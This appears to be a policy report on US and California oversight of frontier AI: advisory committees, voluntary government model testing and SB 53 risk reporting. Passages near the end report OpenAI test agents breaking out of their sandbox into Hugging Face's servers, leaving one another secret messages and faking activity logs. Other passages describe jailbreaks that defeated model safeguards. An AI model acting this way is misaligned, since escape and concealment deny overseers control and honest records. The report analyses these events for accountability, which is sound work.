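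The ruling allowed the public to watch the commission debate its final report, which it approved at an open meeting on 1 March 2021, but the commission had already settled its early direction in closed meetings. Access also did not bring much influence. EPIC used it to ask for binding limits on AI, which the commission did not propose.

### What it said and what stayed secret

The commission's statute provided that the commission's reports "shall be made publicly available, but may include a classified annex", and the main reports are public. The usual wording on classified annexes, by contrast, does not require publication.

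The commission also did classified work. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Warren's office (2022) quotes Schmidt as describing "an analogous team that worked on the secret stuff", which he said had a similar effect on federal spending priorities. The public can therefore tell that classified recommendations existed and that the chairman thought they mattered, but not what they were. FACA lets a committee withhold classified records, so it does not help the public find out.

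In public, the commission mainly described AI as a strategic risk, in that the United States might fall behind a rival. In its interim report of November 2019, quoted in Quartz, it wrote that AI "cannot be separated from the emerging strategic competition with China". In its final report, it called for $40 billion as a "modest down payment", according to Fortune (2023), and for doubling federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026.

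The final report addressed some routes to a global catastrophe. It urged the United States to affirm publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It also warned that AI could help an enemy to engineer a deadlier pathogen. Its safeguards for the government's own systems included risk assessments before use and independent audits. It did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons or estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe.

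The commission's conclusions differed from those of RAND's later assessment largely because Congress asked them different questions. RAND had to consider what could go wrong for civilization, and it listed a pause in AI development among the possible precautions. The commission recommended spending more, but it had been asked how to advance AI, and an equally expert panel with no investments might have given much the same answer.

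### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt kept a large financial interest in AI while he was chairman. Fortune (2020) mentioned his stakes in AI start-ups and his "huge holding" in Google's parent company, Alphabet, that September, but the details came out later, mostly through journalists.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, described Schmidt's AI investments in a December 2022 letter. Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into companies focused on AI. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts with a ceiling of $950 million. The firm had also backed Duality Technologies, which won work from the Pentagon's research agency while Schmidt was chairman of the commission. Schmidt had also invested personally in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI.

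A different complaint concerned China. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* found that in 2019, while Schmidt was publicly warning about Chinese AI, his private foundation put $17 million into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a private equity group with Chinese AI companies in its portfolio. The investment is weak evidence that money shaped his advice, even though it looks inconsistent with his warnings. Tougher American policy towards Chinese AI would, if anything, have hurt it. The stakes in American defence companies are more troubling because the commission's advice could have raised their value.

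Congress had made the commissioners federal employees, and conflict-of-interest law applied to them. According to Warren's letter, the Defense Department treats members of its advisory committees as special government employees and makes them sign a statement withdrawing from "particular matters" that affect their disclosed investments. Taking part in those matters anyway can be a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

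The rule applies to a "particular matter", which plainly includes a decision to give Rebellion Defense a contract. Under government ethics rules, the term generally excludes broad policy choices that affect a large and diverse group of people, and a proposal to double national spending on AI research is arguably such a choice. If so, a chairman could recommend spending that would raise the value of his whole portfolio without breaking the rule, though he could not vote on a contract for one of his companies.

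Schmidt's defenders can point to his disclosures. Records that EPIC obtained show that he filed a 38-page ethics form, and Senator Warren's office accepts that he told the government about Beacon. The law also lets special government employees keep their investments, since few people from industry would serve otherwise. In a 2023 television discussion of who should write the rules for AI, Schmidt made the broader case for relying on industry: "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible."

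None of this helped readers of the commission's report compare its recommendations with the chairman's holdings, because the disclosures went to an ethics official and not to the public. His argument about expertise has the same limit as the physicists' argument about colliders. Knowing what AI can do does not make someone the right judge of how much public money AI companies should get.

Warren's letter mainly accused the Defense Department of lax enforcement and did not establish that Schmidt had broken the law. The department was an awkward recipient because the commission, though it received $10 million from the department, had been independent of it and had closed 14 months earlier, in October 2021. Warren also proposed a law requiring agencies to publish ethics and recusal information for committee members, which would have addressed the real gap in this case. By then Schmidt, Work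 and the commission's executive director had set up a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with money from a Schmidt fund, according to EPIC. Because the project is private and the government does not manage it, it can keep making recommendations without opening its meetings to the public.

### Two panels at Homeland Security

The same questions about membership arose when Homeland Security later set up two advisory panels. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the department to create an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The order relied on a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary exempt a committee from FACA.

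The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, announced 22 members in April 2024. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, alongside academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. Critics objected that companies were advising on the regulation of their own products. The board's membership was broader than the AI commission's, but its company members were also more powerful, since they included the heads of the leading AI developers.

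In November 2024 the department published a framework developed with the board. In it, the department asked AI developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and infrastructure operators to keep people involved in important decisions. The recommendations were voluntary and companies had helped write them, which made agreement easier but limited its value.

The Homeland Intelligence Experts Group, which the department announced in September 2023, advised on intelligence and counterterrorism. Its members included John Brennan and James Clapper, who had held senior intelligence posts under Barack Obama. America First Legal, a conservative group, sued that November on behalf of Richard Grenell, who had been acting Director of National Intelligence under Donald Trump. It argued that the panel leaned heavily towards Democrats and so broke FACA's balance requirement.

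The department agreed in May 2024 to disband the group, and the case ended without a ruling on what "fairly balanced" means. The threat of a judgement was enough to close the panel, but other agencies got no guidance on how to choose a lawful one. The department also lost the group's advice, though adding members with other views might have resolved the complaint.

The AI board ended in January 2025, when the new Trump administration revoked Biden's order on AI and the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The department did not have to find that the board was biased or had done poor work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, committee members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them unless a statute or other founding document provides otherwise. The AI commission's members had more protection because its statute fixed their terms for the life of the commission.

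## Government testing of AI models with their developers

When a government tests an unreleased AI model, the company supplies both the model and expert advice about it. RAND could assess supervolcanoes through library research, and Gryphon could study virus experiments largely from published papers. But a closed model is kept on computers its developer controls, so outsiders can examine it only if the developer gives them access. The developer also holds the training records and the results of its own tests, and it employs many of the people who understand the model best.

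Open models are easier to examine because their developers publish the trained weights, so officials can download a model and test it for as long as they like without asking anyone. But they usually get it on the same day as everyone else, and by then nobody can withdraw it.

### How a joint test works

A voluntary test of a closed model usually goes through seven stages.

1. The developer and the agency agree on access. They settle who may use the model, for how long, on whose computers, and what the testers must keep confidential. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes access subject to terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.
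2. They choose the tests. The agency may know things about hacking or weapons that it cannot show the company, while the company knows what it trained the model to do. Testers often keep some questions secret so that the developer cannot prepare the model for them.
3. The developer supplies a version of the model. An early version leaves time for changes but may differ from the product that the public gets. Testers may also ask for a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, since attackers may later find a way round them.
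4. The testers ask questions, set tasks and try to defeat the safeguards. They often give older models the same tasks for comparison.
5. They share the results with the developer, who can point out mistakes, repair weaknesses and perhaps submit the model again.
6. The developer decides whether and when to release the model. Under a purely voluntary agreement, the agency can only advise.
7. The agency decides what to publish. It removes state secrets, the developer's confidential information and any detail that would help an attacker.

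The developer can affect the findings at most of these stages without asking for changes to the report. The simplest example is how much time it gives testers. Suppose a model's safeguards fail at random once in every 1,000 attempts. Testers have a 26% chance of seeing a failure in 300 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. A short test could therefore lead to an honest but reassuring report on a model with a real weakness. Skilled testers do better because they look for weak points instead of trying at random, but they need time to find them. When a test finds no failures, readers can judge that result much better if the report states how long the test lasted and which version of the model was tested.

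### The 2023 order and the report on weapons

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 combined consultation with a requirement that developers of the largest models tell the government about their training and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on emergency powers to impose this requirement. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024) announced that the group's foundation had sued under the Freedom of Information Act to learn why the order used those powers. The foundation had requested records in November but received no answer from the Commerce Department or its standards agency after nearly two months.

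The same order required the Secretary of Homeland Security to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He had to consult, "as appropriate", experts from the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, universities and independent testing groups. Congress had removed similar wording about outsiders from the 2022 act on catastrophic risk. The laboratories' help was useful, but the order also called for recommendations on regulating or overseeing the models, so the laboratories were advising on how they themselves might be regulated.

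Homeland Security finished its report in April 2024 and published it that June. The report concluded that AI could make it easier to plan or carry out such attacks, and it recommended closer contact among the government, the industry and researchers. It discussed the danger in general terms, which was sensible for the subject but left readers unable to learn how any particular company's model performed.

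### A centre with three names

In November 2023 the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute had no power to demand access to a model, but in August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year it had published reports with its British counterpart on one model from each company.

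The compulsory reports ended when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute remained. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mandate was to serve as the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, concentrate on demonstrable threats to national security such as hacking and biological weapons, and assess both American and foreign models.

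The centre's role grew in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Then Trump's order of 2 June gave the central job to other agencies. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order requires consultation with Commerce through the head of NIST, but does not mention the centre.

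The choice of agencies has advantages, since the NSA knows far more about hacking than a standards body does and can use classified material in its tests. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the cybersecurity agency can do its share, noting that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

About a week after the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, objected in a letter of 26 June and asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and he praised the centre's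 published work on security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On 25 June, a House committee had approved a bill to give the centre a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). At present the executive branch can rename the centre or change its duties without asking Congress.

### The framework of August 2026

Trump's June order also called for a voluntary framework for testing models before release, which officials had to design "with AI developers" within 60 days. It would let a developer ask whether a model counted as a covered frontier model, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners would get the model before the public, possibly well before. Some people in the industry had wanted only 14 days of government access,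 according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, and officials went over it with companies the next day. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those attending. There is no public sign that independent scientists or campaign groups took part in the drafting. If the companies commented separately, the law on advisory committees probably did not apply, so officials had no duty to balance the companies' advice with anyone else's.

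What the public knows of the content comes mainly from leaks. According to people briefed at the White House meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes without naming, the framework:

- covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose risks to national security, but does not clearly define either condition;
- leaves out open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release;
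- limits employees' access to a model during the review, and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it;
- involves officials from several parts of the administration, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the test more relevant to the finished product, but it leaves the developer little time to fix serious problems, and by then a delay may be expensive. The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. Testing before release would be especially valuable for them because nobody can recall an open model after a bad result, whereas a company can restrict or repair a closed one. One possible reason for the exclusion is that officials can study open models later without an agreement.

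### Reasons for the secrecy

The White House official who announced the framework gave no real reason for withholding it. In its Complaint (2026), Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, quotes the official as conceding that the document was unclassified but adding that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies in the process would receive the details.

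Some secrecy is reasonable in a testing programme. If developers knew the exact threshold for a covered model, they could train a model to score just below it, and a list of the abilities that most worry the NSA could guide an attacker. But the order puts the benchmarks and the threshold in a separate classified process, and the framework deals mainly with procedure, such as who may see a model and for how long. Companies also have good reason to protect their designs. The law firm Jenner & Block calls the order's protections critical for developers who want to keep their models from spreading further. The government could protect what companies submit and still publish the rules for submitting it.

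Five Democratic senators raised broader objections on the day the White House announced the framework. In a letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026), they called the government's approach ad hoc and unpredictable, and warned that it could drive customers to Chinese models. They asked who evaluated the risks, under what legal authority, and how a company could appeal. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That format would work well here, because officials could explain the procedure openly and put the hacking benchmarks in the annex.

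Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". The companies that officials left out also cannot prepare for a review whose terms they have not seen.

### The lawsuit over the text

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. The group asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms on which they took part and the legal basis for the programme, but not the classified benchmarks. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the text.

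In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, summed up how much they disclosed in two words: "Very partly". The two sides then narrowed the request, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists 60 pages in all:

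| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories about trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

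The government wrote in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. FOIA's national security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified, so either the remark was wrong or officials classified at least part of the framework later. Executive Order 13526 lets them classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if the agency's head or another senior official personally takes part or directs it.

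The government said it withheld the messages about trusted partners partly because the names came from the laboratories' confidential customer lists. Commercial secrecy therefore helps to conceal which organisations get early access to the most powerful models. As of early November, the government had not released the framework, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

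### How voluntary is it?

The order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence for AI models, but events that same month gave companies reason to cooperate anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, the company had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide. The government let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

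OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 model that month after talks with the administration. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the later framework is voluntary "in name only". According to a more cautious analysis on the legal website Mondaq, taking part may in practice be close to compulsory because a company that declines risks scrutiny and a damaged reputation.

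A government with this much leverage depends less on a company's goodwill than the word "voluntary" suggests. However, the export-control bureau holds that leverage, and the testing centre cannot use it to demand more time or a better version of a model.

### Moves towards the White House

By October 2026 the centre had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from The Information, a technology news site, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

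On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that its director had lost his job within days of his appointment in April. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was now acting director.

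The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It replied that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI, and had asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on the risks. It also promised continued American leadership in the field. It neither confirmed nor denied the reporting arrangement, though the earlier account of the three transfers makes the anonymous claim more plausible.

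Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, and both could happen. Cairncross's office also holds the framework's text and has refused to release it, so an official involved in keeping the rules secret would help supervise some of the people who test the models. There is no evidence yet that anyone has changed a finding, but since the centre no longer publishes, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did.

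### Britain's institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Like the American centre, it depends on voluntary access and cannot block a release. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, since the American centre receives $10 million and the Associated Press puts that at about an eighth of the British figure. The larger budget lets the institute employ more specialists and build its own tests, so it relies less on developers' expertise, though it still needs access to their models.

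The institute now has broad access to models. For its December 2025 report on trends, it used tests of more than 30 leading models, including some that developers had not yet released. It has also published some of its testing software, so outsiders can check part of its method and run similar tests.

The institute does not publish everything it finds. In a 2024 statement of its approach, it planned to release selected results, restrict information that was proprietary, sensitive or relevant to national security, and keep the details of some methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. A developer could reasonably ask the institute to leave out how its safeguards work or products it has not yet announced. The developer would have a weaker case for removing a poor result, but "sensitive" could be interpreted broadly enough to include one. Readers seldom learn who asked for an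 omission.

The institute's first results, published in May 2024, illustrate such limits. It tested five models and found that users could easily get round the safeguards of all of them, but it identified the models only by colours. The public therefore learned of a weakness across the industry without any company having to answer for its own product. Officials could still raise the problem with each developer in private.

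### Do testers soften their findings?

Testers who need a company's permission to test its next model have a reason to go easy on the current one, but the published record gives some evidence that they do not go easy. In November 2024 the American and British institutes reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had voluntarily let them test. They named the model and reported that the American testers had defeated its safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods. Anthropic continued to cooperate with both governments.

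In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that the American centre had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. This shows that the testers looked hard and told the company what they found. It is weaker evidence that they would publish their findings, because OpenAI made the announcement after it had repaired the flaws, when the news also reflected well on the company.

A more striking example comes from the private sector. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the groups reviewed about 1,300 records of the AI agents' activity and published their own analysis within roughly six weeks of the break-in. Although they depended on OpenAI for the records,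 they described a serious failure in detail. But the break-in was already public, so silence would have done little to protect OpenAI's reputation.

The centre's critical reports on DeepSeek are weaker evidence of its independence than they seem. DeepSeek publishes its models, so the centre could test them without permission and had no future access to lose. Criticism of a Chinese rival also suited American policy. A fair test would compare these reports with equally detailed ones on closed American models, but few of those exist.

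In all the favourable examples, outsiders see only the findings that someone chose to release. The public would not know if a tester dropped an awkward test, accepted a shorter deadline or described a result vaguely. An agency could reduce this doubt by committing in advance to publish a short notice of every test, even when the results must stay secret. The notice would give the test's dates, the version of the model and whether the developer had asked for omissions. Laws that require companies to report their own risks, such as California's, also provide information that does not depend on a developer's goodwill towards its testers.

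The clearest loss of public information so far has come from the administration, which reportedly told the centre to stop publishing. No company is known to have asked for this, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies benefit when the centre doesn't publish, but they also lose government test results that could reassure customers more than a developer's own claims.

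The June shutdown could make companies less open with testers. The senators' letter describes the stated reason for the shutdown as a narrow "jailbreak" finding, meaning a way to get round a model's safeguards. Nobody has shown that the centre's own tests produced that finding. Still, a developer that expects one discovered weakness to take its product off the market within hours has a reason to give testers less time and a less revealing version of the model. Developers would risk less by allowing thorough testing if clear public rules set out which findings lead to restrictions and how a company can respond before restrictions are imposed.

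## California's law on confidential risk reports from AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to report on the dangers of their models, whether or not they have agreed to voluntary government testing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish some reports and send others to a state office that keeps them confidential.

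### Who and what the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", those that have trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done at least one of the following:

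- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or committed what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Falls in share prices do not count as damage, and the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

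This threshold is far below a global catastrophe. One threshold in RAND's assessment was 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, 200,000 times as many deaths and 10,000 times as much damage. A low threshold makes sense for a reporting law, because officials would want to know about a model that could help poison 60 people before someone uses a more capable one to poison a city. But a "catastrophic risk" in a Californian filing is not comparable with one in RAND's report. The definition also leaves out harm that builds up over many incidents, such as mass unemployment.

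### What developers report, and to whom

| Document | Recipient | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anyone, on the developer's website | Everything except redactions |
| Transparency report on each new model | Anyone, on the developer's website | Everything except redactions |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | At most, anonymised and combined information |

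Every large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover the security of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The developer must review the framework every year, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

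California sets no minimum safety standard. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, criticizes the law because a developer that finds a catastrophic risk has no general duty to reduce it. A developer must still follow its own framework, and each violation can cost it up to $1 million. This makes the developer's promises enforceable, but also gives it a reason to word them vaguely.

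When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

A company may use a powerful model internally, often with fewer safeguards, for months before the public can use it. Large developers must therefore send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries.

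The act does not specify what an assessment must contain, so a superficial assessment produces a superficial summary. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that reporting rules without minimum requirements give companies a reason to assess their models less rigorously. They also object to limits on sharing what states learn about internal use. California's act expressly lets officials share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. The federal agencies that test models might therefore never see those summaries.

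**Incidents.** A developer must tell the office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
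2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

A developer would not have to report the theft of its model's weights, even by a foreign intelligence service, if nobody was hurt. A report need only give the date, a brief description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

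Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' warnings are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot use that law to obtain them. The Legislature said it exempted them because disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, and send it to the Legislature and the governor. The act does not expressly require the office to publish the report, which need not include anything from the internal-use summaries. So few companies are large enough to report incidents that the office may also find it hard to make its report both anonymous and useful. Readers would learn little about the danger from a count of incidents alone, but they could identify a company from the description of one unusual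 incident.

### Redactions compared with a classified annex

A developer may redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as the same concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

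The duty to explain improves on the usual provision for classified annexes, which does not require an agency to tell the public what kind of material it has moved to the annex, or why. If a developer removes the results of a hacking test, for example, it should normally say that it has removed test results and why, so that readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

The main weakness is that the developer, which has a reputation to protect, decides what to remove from its framework. Officials can misuse classification too, but they must follow rules, and government reviewers can examine the originals. Congressional committees can read a classified annex that an agency sends them. SB 53 does not require a developer to show the full text of its framework to anyone, and it gives no state office the right to demand it.

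The Attorney General can sue a developer over a document that does not comply, and could presumably seek the full text as evidence. He would first need a reason to suspect that the redactions were improper, most likely a tip from an employee. The act protects staff who manage the most serious risks if they report a suspected violation to him. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed.

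Developers must keep the full text for only five years, and withheld material can take longer than that to become public. The public waited 14 years for the 28 pages withheld from the congressional report on the September 11 attacks.

The European Union requires developers to give its regulator more information than California does, but the public gets less. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must supply their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and the frameworks must meet specified criteria for managing risk. California requires developers to publish their frameworks but sets no such criteria. The EU also covers more models, because it presumes systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's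 threshold, and can designate others on different grounds. Because the AI Office is a specialist body and receives the frameworks directly, it is better placed to question them than someone reading a redacted version online, but outsiders have to trust it to do so. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, so American officials might eventually learn about American models from the EU.

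### How the law was prepared

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a dangerous model down, and would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies of developers' records. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and asked a group of outside experts for advice.

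The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out the group's advice that June in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, under the motto "trust but verify". They compared AI with tobacco, whose makers had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. They argued that policymakers and outside experts need access to what AI developers know, because developers know most about their own models.

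Wiener rewrote his new bill around these recommendations in July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes lawmakers then made to meet opponents' objections. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and made developers' assessments of internal models confidential instead of requiring developers to publish them.

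Without the audits and the public assessments, the state is less able to do the "verify" part of the experts' motto. The public also had little time to respond to the final changes. The latest version was dated 5 September, and the committee considered it on 11 September. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

Three campaign groups, including Encode Justice, sponsored the bill. Anthropic supported it, and OpenAI lobbied against it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it outright, and three other business associations opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

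Some of the outside experts have since moved to organisations that the law affects. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) advises California on how to apply the law, including which companies it should cover. It discloses that Cuéllar, one of its writers, now works for Anthropic and that Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has joined OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has moved to the Office of Emergency Services. These moves do not show that the advice was biased, and the state office needs people who understand the technology. But experts who may later work for a regulated company have a stake that they may not be able to disclose in advance.

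### Disputes over compliance in 2026

The California Office of Emergency Services has opened a confidential online portal for the reports. The office's public page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, does not list the number of filings, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether companies are sending their summaries on time.

The first dispute concerned a company's compliance with its own framework. In February, Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) reported an allegation about the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that OpenAI was calling its own criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan. A small website's account of an allegation by one of the law's backers is weak evidence of a violation, but it illustrates how hard it can be to enforce a company's own wording.

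A more serious case arose in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during an internal test. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

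Snow's conclusion is plausible but not obvious. Nobody was physically hurt and the known financial damage was small, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions in July:

- **Deception.** The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide it.
- **The exception for tests.** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the law as excluding this kind of evaluation altogether. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, which fits the text better. It covers tests designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills.
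- **Increased catastrophic risk.** They considered this the hardest condition to meet, because the break-in was a long way from mass injury or $1 billion in damage.

The evidence of deception became stronger after the hearing. In late August, METR, one of the research groups OpenAI had invited to investigate, reported that the AI agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The third condition remains debatable, but the office answered publicly before this evidence came out. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the hearing, did not mention the deception category in its summary of the law.

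Officials might have learned less from a mandatory report than from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure, since the act requires only a short description. But the voluntary investigation had limits that state investigators would not have had to accept. According to Mission Local, the outside researchers could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

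After the break-in, Fortune (2026) quoted critics who thought the models had reached the "critical" danger level in OpenAI's framework. If they had, OpenAI was legally required to do whatever the framework specified for that level, even if the incident was not reportable. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this.

Only the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue for penalties under the act. In February he told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026), and he has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. The maximum penalty for one violation is only 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, so bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine.

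### Proposals to strengthen or override the law

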